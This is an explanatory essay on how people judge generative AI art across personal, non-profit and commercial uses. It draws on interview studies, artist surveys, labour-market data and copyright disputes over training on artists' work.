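# Public attitudes to generative AI in art: personal, non-profit and commercial use

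## What people are asked to judge, and how their answers are measured

Generative AI is software that produces images, text, music or video from a prompt, after training on large collections of existing work. Many people oppose its use in art, and a good number of them object more strongly to some uses than to others. On this view, making a picture for private enjoyment (personal use) is a minor matter, sharing one publicly for free (non-profit use) is a little worse, and selling one (commercial use) is worst. Surveys and experiments can test whether people really judge this way, but they need to be careful about exactly what people are judging.

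### How the software works, and the dispute over its training

An image generator is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Developers repeatedly show the network examples, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the result, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The examples are mostly images with captions. Many generators learn from them how to remove visual noise from an image, so that they can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits the prompt.

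Artists complain that developers took their work without asking and used it to train image generators that compete with them. The Graphic Artists Guild told the Copyright Office that LAION, the dataset behind many of these generators, contained over 5 billion images scraped from online sources, including pirate sites. Developers reply that licensing so many works would be impractical, and some of their defenders add that a model learns from pictures much as an art student does. The Office rejected that comparison, reasoning that students have no right to copy every book in a library either, and that people don't learn from perfect copies at a machine's speed.

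People who answer surveys about AI art are judging a practice whose legality American courts have not settled for images. The question depends largely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, but it concerned a legal search tool. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), dates the decision to September 29, 2026 and calls it a disservice to fair use. In the artists' class action against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, the judge has postponed the main hearing to September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In a separate suit over about 104,000 car photographs,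 three of those four companies argue that their training was fair use and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", as PayAuthors notes in *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

Two kinds of disclosure are easy to confuse. Output disclosure means telling the audience or buyer that the maker used AI. Training-data disclosure means a developer stating which works went into the model. Either can happen without the other. For example, a seller can label every print honestly without knowing what the model was trained on. In a survey of about 250 artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 81% agreed that developers should have to disclose in detail the art and images they train on. That figure doesn't show what the same artists think about labels on finished pictures, which could lead audiences to rate the work lower (the disclosure penalty).

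### Who sees it, who gains, who loses work

Personal use means making something with AI for oneself or a few friends, without selling it or showing it to a wider audience. Non-profit use means sharing AI-made work publicly without earning from it. Commercial use means using AI-made work to earn money or save costs, whether the user is a lone seller or a company. These categories combine separate questions: who sees the work, who earns or saves money by it, and whose paid work it might replace. The last question concerns displacement, which occurs when human artists lose paid work because someone used AI output instead.

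Take one picture, a generated portrait of a red-haired knight, and put it to six uses.

| Use of the portrait | Who sees it | Who earns or saves money | Whose paid work it might replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept private | Its maker | Nobody, unless the maker pays the AI company | Usually nobody's |
| Used in a game with friends | A handful of players | The players, if they would otherwise have paid an artist | A character artist's, in some groups |
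| Posted online | Anyone | Nobody directly, though the poster may gain followers | No particular job |
| Printed in a charity booklet | The charity's readers | The charity saves a fee | An illustrator's |
| Sold as a print | Browsers and buyers | The seller | Another printmaker's |
| Used in a company's advert | A mass audience | The company, through lower costs and perhaps more sales | An illustrator's or photographer's |

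The rows do not increase steadily in reach, financial benefit or lost income for artists. A portrait posted online may reach far more people than one in a booklet. The charity's booklet is commercial by the definition above because it saved an illustrator's fee, though it looks non-profit because it earns nothing. The booklet may also have cost human artists more than a print that sits unsold on a market stall.

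Displacement is the hardest question for an outsider to answer, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Friends who generate character portraits for a game take work from artists if they used to commission those portraits, but not if they would never have paid for them, and the game looks the same either way. The U.S. Copyright Office also describes a slower kind of loss, which it calls market dilution. In its example, thousands of generated romance novels enter the market and the human-written ones in the training data are likely to sell less, even if no output resembles any of them. Meta told the Office that fair-use law does not count this sort of general competition as harm, and the Office admitted to being in "uncharted territory". Whoever is right about the law, dilution does not require a sale, because free portraits also compete for attention.

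The everyday meaning of "commercial" is also unsettled. *Defining "Noncommercial"* (2009) reports a survey of American internet users, commissioned by Creative Commons, the organisation behind a family of free copyright licences, well before image generators existed. Respondents readily called a use commercial if it earned the user money or involved online advertising. They rated uses by individuals, by organisations or for charity as less commercial, but not clearly noncommercial. People who made money from their own creative work generally rated the same uses as less commercial than other respondents did. Hobbyists and professionals may therefore interpret the same survey question differently.

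Judges have had similar trouble with gains other than money. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a 2012 ruling that an archbishop profited from religious texts he gave away, partly because he stood to gain recognition. It also cites a 2024 ruling that a better reputation did not make the Internet Archive's use of books commercial. The followers someone gains by posting a free portrait fall somewhere between these two cases.

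### What each kind of study can show

Interviews let people give reasons in their own words and reconsider partway through. They show which reasons people have and something about how each person weighs them. They can't show how common those reasons are. For instance, the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) objected to training without consent, but finding out how many artists agree with them requires another method.

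Surveys count how many people hold a view, and the results depend on who answered. A convenience sample consists of people recruited because they were easy to reach, and its percentages describe only those people. Creative Commons, for example, surveyed the US online population and also ran an open poll, which drew people already familiar with its licences. The poll's respondents were much less likely than the survey's to call money-making advertising "definitely" commercial, so with the poll alone, Creative Commons would have underestimated how commercial most US internet users find such advertising.

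A representative poll matches its sample to a population as closely as the pollster can manage, but it asks few questions. If the only question is about "AI art", nobody can tell whether a respondent was picturing a birthday card or a film poster.

To learn whether a detail *changes* people's judgement, researchers need a vignette experiment, which gives random groups versions of a short scenario that differ in one or more details and compares their answers. One group might read that Anna generated the picture of the knight for her bedroom wall, and another that she sold it for thirty dollars. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the sale. This works even in a convenience sample, though the difference might be larger or smaller among other people, and participants are still judging an imaginary person.

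Comparing personal with commercial uses can show whether money affects people's judgments only if the other details stay the same. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) randomly gave 197 participants either personal or professional uses of AI, none of them artistic, and found the personal ones more acceptable. This fits the familiar ordering, but the scenarios also differed in job displacement and subject matter. Every professional scenario put AI into a job that people now do, such as lawyer or schoolteacher, while the personal ones were all about health and included an app that suggests tasty, healthy food swaps. The study therefore helps show which uses people accept, but provides very little evidence about whether money was the reason.

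Moral acceptability is how right or wrong people judge a use to be, which is distinct from how much they like the result and the most they would pay for it. Someone may find an AI-generated picture beautiful but think it wrong to sell it. Another person may see nothing wrong with selling it but refuse to pay for half a minute of typing. A third may disapprove of the sale but buy a print because it is cheap.

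*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) tested the link between liking and paying. In the experiment, 117 people rated text from four unnamed language models and then bid for access. A random draw set the price, and participants bought access only if they had bid at least that much, so it made sense to bid what access was worth to them. Participants had consistent preferences about style, but their ratings of aesthetic quality had no statistically significant relationship with their bids. The sample was small and the product was text, so the result doesn't show how the art market behaves, but it is a reason for caution about using ratings to infer what people will pay.

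Some questionnaires ask about different judgements separately. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) asked Chinese painters in separate items whether unauthorised training is unethical, whether AI-generated works have artistic value, and whether AI-assisted works should cost less. Mun and colleagues asked respondents separately whether a tool should exist and whether they would use it.

### Twenty interviews and a generated image

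*Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky, held between June and August 2026. Both social networks divide control among users, developers and server operators rather than leaving it to one company, and both have a reputation for hostility to AI. When Bluesky's developers released Attie, a tool that uses a language model to build custom feeds, its account became the second-most-blocked on the network within days.

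Each interview covered seven scenarios. In the first four, AI writes a post from bullet points, makes an image to accompany a post, shortens a post, or corrects its grammar. In the other three, it summarises a feed, curates one, or helps users put into words what they want to see. The interviewer asked how participants felt about each scenario, whether they would use AI that way, whether they would be okay with others doing so, and what change would make them feel very differently.

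The researchers sorted the considerations that came up into three groups: technology, integration and use. Technology covers what the software is and the concerns it raises, including energy use, training data, bias and who owns the servers. Integration covers how people bring it into a shared space, for example with a label or an off switch. Use covers what the AI does, how much it leaves for the person to do, and whether the task needed AI at all.

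The image scenario is a public, unpaid use, closest to the third row of the table above. Three participants, P4, P9 and P12, took quite different positions on it. P12 avoided generating art out of concern for visual artists, who would probably suffer most. P4 first asked why anyone would not just search for an openly available picture, then accepted that people will generate images regardless and wanted them to disclose it. P9 said that generated images consume far more resources than text, plainly replace a picture that someone else made or that the user could have made, and need a clear label.

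P6 saw little point in generating an image when people could share existing ones or their own creations, and P13 worried that the generator would add things the user never meant to say.

P4, P9 and P12 might all answer "against" to a single for-or-against question, but a label would satisfy P4's main condition and one of P9's while leaving P12's worry about artists unaddressed. P12's answer is also a rule for P12's own conduct, and the published excerpt doesn't demand that other people stop. Sorting the reasons takes judgement too. The researchers coded that excerpt as a concern about training data, but most of it is about people with no drawing skill suddenly producing something like art, and what this does to artists, which sounds closer to displacement.

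Opinions also depended on the case. P9 gave energy use much less weight when the AI was writing text. P1 started from "AI bad!" but found some worthwhile uses, and P10 was less anti-AI than expected. The softening in the paper's title comes from P12, who was talking about feed summaries rather than pictures. P17 thought that lower energy use, or a fair system of consent and payment for training data, could change some opinions.

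The interviewees were 20 volunteers on networks whose users often care strongly about independence from large companies, and Mahinpei and colleagues expect that this influenced the answers. Because the scenarios mostly varied what the AI did, the researchers do not treat how often a reason came up as a sign of its importance. A larger limitation for ordering uses from personal to commercial is that no one sells anything in any of the seven scenarios. The interviews are good evidence that people attach conditions to their approval, but they do not test whether profit is one of those conditions.

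Mixed views like these also appear in survey results. In *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, 152 of the artists agreed that AI models are a threat to art workers, and 116 agreed that AI art models are a positive development for art. About 250 people answered, so at least 16 must have agreed with both.

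## The view that personal use is acceptable and profit is not

Someone who generates a portrait of a knight for their bedroom wall takes no commission from an artist if they would otherwise have left the wall bare. The picture also deceives nobody, because its only viewer typed the prompt. A publisher that puts the same picture on a book cover may have replaced an illustrator, and readers may mistake it for a painting. This difference in how a picture can affect other people is the best reason to tolerate private use while objecting to sales. People can hold this view without thinking it is wrong to make money from art.

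Paid work offers chances to deceive. Envato, which sells design templates and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 creatives and found that over half don't tell clients they use AI, as May reported in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (2026). A client who wants handmade work and isn't told may well be paying for work made with AI. Silence isn't always deceit, though, since some clients won't care and others will have guessed.

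### Fifteen interviews with queer artists

Two artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* said, in almost these words, that personal use is acceptable and profit is not. Jordan Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for about an hour each between March and May 2024, and the paper appeared in April 2026. The artists' median age was 26, and their work ranged from fan fiction and video games to ceramics and crochet. Only P1, a game developer, made a living mainly from art, though five others had occasionally sold pieces. Eight never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one used it sometimes. Nine disliked it, most of them strongly, while four were neutral and two liked it.

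P3, who writes fan fiction and embroiders, told the interviewer, "I feel like using it for your own purposes is fine, perhaps". She was "way less comfortable" with a use that took away people's jobs or made a profit, and didn't say which she minded more. The two objections don't always apply together. A studio that fills a game with AI artwork may take away a job and still lose money, while a hobbyist may make a small profit on a print that no artist would have drawn.

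P11, who writes science fiction and draws digitally, cared whether a use was personal or public and whether it was for profit, but profit mattered more. She had few qualms about private use or about public use for non-profit purposes. She saw a need for "more regulation and transparency" in for-profit use, but didn't call for a ban. She therefore grouped personal and non-profit use together, where the usual ordering separates them. Her call for transparency also went beyond for-profit use, because she wished that AI images on social media carried labels, which would cover pictures that people post for free.

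P3 judged her own use more strictly than her principle required. She felt guilty about having once asked a language model to explain a technical concept to her, even though this use was private. She called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values", citing lost jobs and training without consent. "Fine, perhaps" may therefore describe what she would tolerate from other people.

P10's opinions are harder to fit into this view. P10's main worry was that people use AI at the expense of working artists, writers and actors. But P10 sided with animators accused of using AI on a recent film, because a tool that makes a job a bit easier seemed like a good application. The animators were presumably paid and the film presumably sold tickets, so P10 seems not to have minded profit much in itself.

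Taylor and colleagues write that their participants often distinguished making money from personal use and typically thought personal use was more ethical. They don't say how many did, and they cite only P3 and P11 on this point.

### Art as a relationship, and artists as workers

The researchers explain these judgements using the theorist José Esteban Muñoz's view of queer art as a way for people to build a shared world and refuse the alienation of capitalism. Five participants make art as gifts. P12 crochets for his friends, and P13 gives friends pottery to remind them that they are loved. People who make art this way saw a generated picture as a product with nobody behind it.

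They also expected employers to use generative AI against artists. P6 imagined managers handing artists the new tool and cutting the deadline from a week to two days. P14 said he could tell when a firm hadn't budgeted for an illustrator "because they had a Midjourney subscription". P8 blamed the economy more than the software, and thought nobody would be having these conversations if artists didn't need to make money from their art.

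The complaints about exploitation and lost relationships lead to different verdicts on private use. If the problem is exploitation, a picture that nobody sells and nobody would have commissioned does no harm. If the problem is that AI removes the person from the art, a generated birthday card for a friend could be worse than a generated advert, because the friend might have hoped for some care, which nobody expects from an advert. Participants who accepted private use must have been thinking mostly about exploitation, or about pictures that people keep to themselves.

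They also refused AI on other grounds. P10 avoided it because developers had trained it on people's work without asking. P13 no longer posts art online and shows it only person to person. P3 has seen fan writers put "do not scrape" notices above their stories but doubts that they stop anybody. P11 would never let AI write her fiction, but she has used it to look things up and to edit pitch letters or synopses for writing competitions. A pitch letter is more or less a sales document, so in practice P11 also distinguished her creative work from the chores around it.

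The participants were blunter about disclosure. P1 said that people mainly seem to use AI to scam others, and P7 found it more and more like deception. P3 compared AI to machine embroidery, which is often faster and cheaper than hand embroidery. She accepts machine embroidery because the people who do it don't try to pass it off as handwork. P2 and P4 wanted people to be open about using AI. P11 favored labels for a practical reason, saying that an artist who suspects infringement can't track the picture down without them.

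When pictures aren't labelled, viewers try to work out for themselves whether AI was used. Participants described counting fingers in suspicious pictures, and P3 mostly saw AI fan art because somebody was denouncing it. P10 had seen people accuse artists of using AI when they had drawn every line themselves, and P3's friends now record time-lapses of their drawing as a defence. Taylor and colleagues are wary of making such proof compulsory, since it could give technology companies more power, and they think a single "AI-generated" label is too crude for the many ways people use the software. The problem hardly arises for a picture that stays on its maker's wall, but it does for pictures posted publicly for free, such as the fan art in P3's feed.

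These findings come from a sceptical group. The researchers invited both positive and negative attitudes, received mostly negative ones, and then chose to investigate the scepticism in more detail. At least six participants belonged to a fan community, and some such communities disapprove of earning money from one's work with or without AI, so part of the objection to profit may predate generative AI. The findings are also two years old, and the technology has changed since early 2024, when viewers could still hope to recognise a generated picture by errors in the hands. The researchers don't claim to speak for queer artists in general, and they expect that people who make a living from their art, such as full-time screenwriters, may see things differently.

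### How much work artists have lost

Apart from concerns about honesty, the complaint against commercial use rests on the belief that AI harms artists' livelihoods. In a survey of 549 illustrators by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* first reported the finding in English, and *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, gives the details. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could put a figure on the loss, over half had lost at least £2,500 in twelve months, and nearly a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. Of the illustrators who place themselves in a marginalised group, 60% reported losing work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest.

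The jobs that remain have changed too. Clients had sent AI-generated images to 62% of the illustrators as part of a brief or mood board, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one. Almost a third faced pressure to accept lower fees. The association warns against blaming AI for everything, because a poor economy and years of tight creative budgets were also hurting illustrators.

Other surveys word the question differently and give both lower and higher figures. Among 689 British comics creators, 36% believe or know that they have lost work or income to AI, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*. In Japan, 22% of about 300 creators said that AI had cut their income over the past year, most often because companies placed fewer orders, according to a survey by the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association, reported in Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. But *How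 Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports that 54% of 378 professional visual artists, nearly all of whom dislike the technology, said it had reduced their income.

PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey by the British Association of Photographers that also found a 10% rise in respondents' income. Both findings can be true, since a photographer can lose one job to AI and win two others, so the share who have lost work doesn't measure what the profession earns. However, only about a fifth of the members replied, and anyone who had given up photography was unlikely to be among them.

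Artists also have to guess why a client stopped contacting them, but data from freelance platforms don't depend on such guesses. Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from that of a general slump. They compare job posts before and after image generators arrived, both in categories that AI can do and in categories that it can't. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found a 17% drop in posts for image creation, and that Hui and colleagues found lower employment and earnings among freelance artists. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports double-digit falls in graphic design and 3D modelling jobs.

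However, *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that Jing Liu and colleagues found no such effect for image-based work in 2023. They were measuring the impact of ChatGPT, which at first produced only text, so their result is weak evidence about image generators.

The evidence is less clear for creative workers as a whole. According to Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year, without a general recession. Politano thinks it is extremely hard to prove how much of this is due to AI, partly because media firms keep quiet about using it, for fear of a backlash and of weakening their copyrights. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that job postings for creative professionals rose over six months and calls the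 change "redistribution rather than replacement", though Adobe sells AI image tools and presumably has an interest in that conclusion. The Association for Cultural Economics International reports that exposure to AI is associated more with changes in hours than with changes in earnings. Gallup notes that concerts remained central to artistic life after the arrival of recorded music, but that photography reduced demand for portrait painting, a more worrying precedent for illustrators.

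Image generators seem quite likely to have taken paid work from illustrators and designers, but it is much less certain that creative workers as a group are poorer as a result. In the surveys that identify who stopped buying, it was mostly clients and companies. This fits the view that commercial use is the problem, although people who are asked about clients will naturally mention them.

### Whether the user would have hired an artist

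Illustrators can notice when a client stops hiring them, but they can hardly see the commissions they lose to private users who make pictures with AI instead. Those losses could still be large, because so many people now make pictures this way. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 American adult citizens, 31% had used AI to create or edit images, 26% hadn't but would consider it, and 37% wouldn't. YouGov asked each respondent about a random 15 of its 23 tasks, so only about 700 people answered about images. It also counted people who had only edited an image, such as by erasing a stranger from a holiday photo, and didn't ask whether anyone sold the result. Far fewer respondents had used AI to make video (13%) or poetry and lyrics (13%).

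America has roughly 240 million adult citizens, so 31% is over 70 million people. If one in a hundred of them would otherwise have paid an artist once, artists have lost about 700,000 commissions. That share is hypothetical, and the real one could be ten times higher or close to zero. However, many artists do still take private commissions, according to Darren Di Lieto, who runs a survey of illustrators (quoted in The Daily Cartoonist, 2025).

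*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, by sorting over 36,000 personal and work conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's categories. Art and illustration made up 5.9% of the conversations but only 1.1% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2026. The category's share of posts had fallen by 0.14 percentage points, or about a ninth, in a year. Video and animation made up 1% of the conversations, and its share of Upwork's posts rose by 1.4 points.

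This looks like substitution, with people making their own illustrations and hiring someone for video. Across a longer period, 43 of 63 categories fit that pattern, in that their share of freelance work fell where ChatGPT use was relatively heavy and rose where it was light. However, graphic design lost as much share on Upwork as illustration did over the last year, although it is far more common there than in ChatGPT. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, say the two datasets don't match well enough to establish much about substitution. A share can also shrink while the number of jobs grows, and the data don't show whether people who asked ChatGPT for an illustration would otherwise have hired anyone.

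Someone who defends private use can answer that nobody has a duty to commission art. A person who learns to draw, or who hangs up a postcard, also leaves an illustrator without a fee, and no one calls that wrong. This answer is good for any single user but weaker for tens of millions of users at once, though in that case the blame probably belongs to whoever built and sold the tool rather than to each user. The defender could also concede that private use is fine unless it replaces a commission, as it would for friends who used to pay for their character portraits. On that view, whether a use is acceptable depends on whether it displaces paid work, and profit is only a rough sign of where displacement is likely.

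Free public sharing looks more harmful than P11's leniency would suggest. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examines Pixiv, a major site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who didn't adopt AI as a main tool posted significantly less after the launch, and viewers bookmarked their pictures less. Comic artists were less affected because comics need a consistent style across panels, which was hard to get from a generator.

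Uploads may also have fallen because some artists withdrew their work, as P13 did. According to PetaPixel, the Association of Photographers saw a 46% drop in the pictures its members show publicly on their websites, which it attributes mostly to worry about scraping. But that worry doesn't explain the lost bookmarks as easily, and those matter because many illustrators find customers through the attention their work gets.

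### The developer's profit from private use

Someone who pays a monthly fee and sells nothing usually counts as a personal user, but the fee goes to a developer running a business. If AI art is objectionable because of profit, it is odd to excuse the customers whose fees supply that profit. P10 and P3 felt similarly, and avoided the software partly out of solidarity with other artists.

The usual reply is that people judge buyers and sellers separately. Someone who buys a pencil isn't in the pencil trade, and one subscription makes no difference to a large company. The comparison works only if the pencil maker obtained the wood honestly, and many artists deny that AI companies obtained their training data honestly. Without that complaint, the reply is fair, because few people think a hobby becomes commercial when the hobbyist pays for materials.

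Another reply is to change the supplier. Taylor and colleagues suggest licences for models and datasets similar to "copyleft", a free-software rule that requires people who build on a work to keep their versions free as well. Artists could still practise techniques with such a model, while companies might find it unappealing. The researchers also imagine a generator that produces one image a week, which would be useless to a manager with a deadline but might suit someone who wants a picture for personal use.

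Developers could instead share their income with the artists whose work they train on. This would change who profits, but it might not save any commissions. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) uses a theoretical economic model to show that creators who receive a share of AI sales can end up better off even as AI takes more of their own sales, because they also earn money from supplying training data. Demand for the creators' own work can recover if users have to put a lot of effort into prompting.

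### Small sellers and large companies

A musician with no budget might put the red-haired knight on an album cover and sell forty copies. No illustrator would lose a fee, because the musician would otherwise have used a blurry phone photo. If the objection is that AI displaces illustrators, this is barely different from hanging the knight on a bedroom wall, but if the objection is to profit, the musician belongs with the publisher. P3's comments suggest she would object to the album cover, since making a profit was enough to bother her.

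Many people would excuse the musician, and artists think similarly when they set their own prices. Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* reports on a survey of 403 illustrators, and the design firm ZURB highlights one who said that art for an indie band's T-shirt shouldn't cost what Apple would pay for art that drives its revenue. The comment was about fees for human work, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A company that could easily pay an artist but uses AI instead saves money at the artist's expense, which isn't true of a band that couldn't have paid.

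However, small buyers matter a lot to small artists. If every band excuses its own use of AI, the loss falls on illustrators who draw for bands rather than those with contracts from Apple. The Daily Cartoonist reported that in 2025 median earnings in the US and Britain were already falling for part-time illustrators while rising for full-time ones, though it didn't attribute this to AI in particular. P1 was also critical of small operators who use AI, comparing it to "asset flipping", where a developer buys ready-made parts, throws together a game and sells it.

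*But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of digital art commissions, notes that artists who charge for their work often describe the payment as compensation for labour and materials rather than profit. This is a reasonable defence for artists selling their work at a convention, but a much weaker one for someone selling AI-generated prints that took half a minute of typing, regardless of the scale of their sales.

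Some small sellers are using AI while also losing work to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, seven said that it was replacing human work, and six were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor who uses AI himself, said that a logo which once took three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people are losing their jobs as a result. Selling AI-assisted work does not reliably increase income either. According to May, only one in four creatives in the Envato survey reported any financial benefit.

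Anyone who objects to all profit from AI art would have to condemn Rahman as well as the clients who now expect a logo by lunchtime. The regulation P11 demanded could treat them differently. P6 went further and wanted artists to focus less on whether anyone should use AI and more on workers' rights, including rules for how employers treat the people who have to use it.

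## The view that consent and payment for training decide

Many artists believe that developers wronged them before anyone typed a prompt, by copying their pictures to train a model. If they are right, there seems to be little reason to judge a private user less harshly than a seller. The portrait of the red-haired knight depends as much on the training pictures when it hangs on a bedroom wall as when it sells for thirty dollars. On this view, what matters is whether the artists whose work went into the model agreed to the training and were paid fairly for it.

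### Using what someone else took

Goetze (2024) concludes in *AI Art is Theft* that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. The idea draws on John Locke's theory of property, which gives people a right to the fruits of their labour. An illustrator may spend ten years learning to draw hands, and a developer who trains a model on her pictures benefits from those years without paying her. Goetze adds that if this is correct, many other uses of AI also rely on theft, so anyone who gives up image generators for this reason may have to give up chatbots too.

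A stolen bicycle is a comparable case. Someone who knowingly rides it for fun is using another person's property just as much as someone who delivers pizzas on it. Riding only for fun doesn't entitle the rider to keep the bicycle. The courier may owe the owner some of the earnings as well as the bicycle, so profit could still affect how much a user owes.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the illustrator still has her pictures. It also isn't obvious why a wrong done in training would make the user blameworthy. Perhaps users share the blame because they support the developer, by paying a subscription or by adding to the user numbers that attract investors. That reason wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who downloads a free model and runs it on a home computer without the developer knowing. Or perhaps people shouldn't benefit from a wrong even if they did nothing to encourage it. The hobbyist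 would then be at fault, but so, it seems, would a friend who visits and enjoys looking at the knight, and few people would blame the friend.

Developers and their defenders deny that the training was wrong. According to *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), they appeal to fair use in the United States and, in Europe, to copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Some of these exceptions cover only non-commercial research. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that an AI model looks for patterns in data and is "not looking to make copies". That describes the purpose of the finished model better than it describes how developers build it, since they do copy the works to train on them. Even if the courts decide that the copying was legal, artists could still reasonably think it unfair.

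### Whether human artists do the same

Artists also learn from other people's pictures without asking. The U.S. Copyright Office answers that people don't learn from perfect copies at a machine's speed. This helps explain why training might do more damage, but not why it would be theft when sketching in a museum isn't, since how fast someone takes something doesn't determine whether it is theft.

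A better answer is that scraping breaks rules artists already have about imitation. One of the artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* compared scraping to tracing, which fan artists condemn when somebody copies another fan's picture without credit or permission. Fan artists draw characters that other people invented, so they don't object to all borrowing.

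People who hold this view judge AI training by what artists agreed to when they shared their work. Someone who posts a picture online invites other people to look at it, and probably to learn from it, because artists have always learned from each other's work. Ten years ago, hardly anyone who posted a picture was inviting a company to build a product with it. Artists who post today know that scrapers may take their work, but knowing about a risk isn't agreeing to it.

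People can therefore hold the argument from training without objecting to anyone looking at pictures or learning from them. The argument is less able to explain objections to imitating style. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) points out that copyright law has generally let people work in someone else's style. Illustrators who join a long-running comic imitate their predecessors for a living. Many artists nevertheless don't want generators to offer their style to anybody who types their name. If they accept such imitation from people, their objection to the generator is probably about its scale, or about the work they will lose to it. Those objections are about how people use the model, and they would remain even if the developer had paid for every picture.

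### Professionals who refuse

Objections to training lead some artists to refuse AI altogether and others to set conditions. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 85% never used generative AI in their work and 88% never used image generators. Almost all (99%) disliked generative AI, and 92% strongly disliked it.

The researchers recruited 35 of these people through flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from online communities and had to provide evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link to the survey. Anyone who had earned any income from visual art could take part, but three-quarters of those who answered the question made their living mainly from art.

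Checking portfolios keeps out impostors but doesn't make a sample representative. The first author, also a professional illustrator, asked artists in a personal network to share the survey, and respondents were not paid. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which the researchers admit may have attracted artists with strong negative opinions and put off neutral ones. The share of professional artists who dislike AI is therefore probably below 99%, though how far below is unknown.

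The artists also had different reasons for refusing. One, an illustrator and painter, experimented with the image generators NightCafe and Midjourney while they were in development, but stopped after learning that the developers had used art without the artists' permission. Another illustrator gave up because the tools never produced anything usable. Consent and payment might win back the first artist, but the second would need a generator that produced usable work. Jiang and colleagues report no question about licensed models, so the survey can't show how many of the 85% would use one.

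Artists can't always choose whether to deal with AI. Roughly a third of respondents said their clients or superiors encouraged its use, roughly a third said theirs discouraged it, and 32% said theirs did neither. Discouragement mostly came from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputations. Encouragement was more common in formal employment, where one boss announced that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". A third of respondents also said they now had less time to finish a task.

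Some artists who never use an image generator still have to work from generated pictures that clients send them. If everyone who benefits from the training shares in the wrong, so do these artists, which seems harsh when they need the income. It would be more reasonable to say that the wrong in training counts against every use, but that people with little choice deserve less blame. By this reasoning, someone who generates a picture of a knight for fun may deserve more blame than an employee who generates images for pay, because the private user has plenty of choice.

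### Terms that creative workers would accept

Campaigners often sum up what artists want as consent, credit and compensation. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 creative workers about each of these in hour-long interviews. Seven worked in art and design, six were writers, and most of the rest wrote software. The researchers found them through personal contacts and the freelance marketplace Fiverr.

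All 20 participants wanted compensation if a developer trained a model on their work, although many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. Almost all wanted a developer to ask them first, and the exceptions were employees who thought their employer owned the work. Credit was less popular. Some participants thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, and others didn't want their names attached to pictures they couldn't control. One designer dreaded a far-right group making images with a model trained on the designer's work.

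The same designer didn't much mind a company training on designs made for an employer, but "would be mad" about personal projects, and never wanted anyone to profit from "the stuff that I really care about". Other participants made a similar distinction. This reverses the usual ordering, since personal work needs more protection than commercial work, but it concerns the model's training data rather than its output.

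The interviews also show that signed consent can mean little. A software engineer at a large company said the company could do whatever it wanted with its employees' code, so they couldn't really refuse. Another engineer was fairly comfortable with training only because the tools weren't yet powerful enough to threaten anyone's job. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so by that engineer's reasoning the consent may no longer hold. Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology advances.

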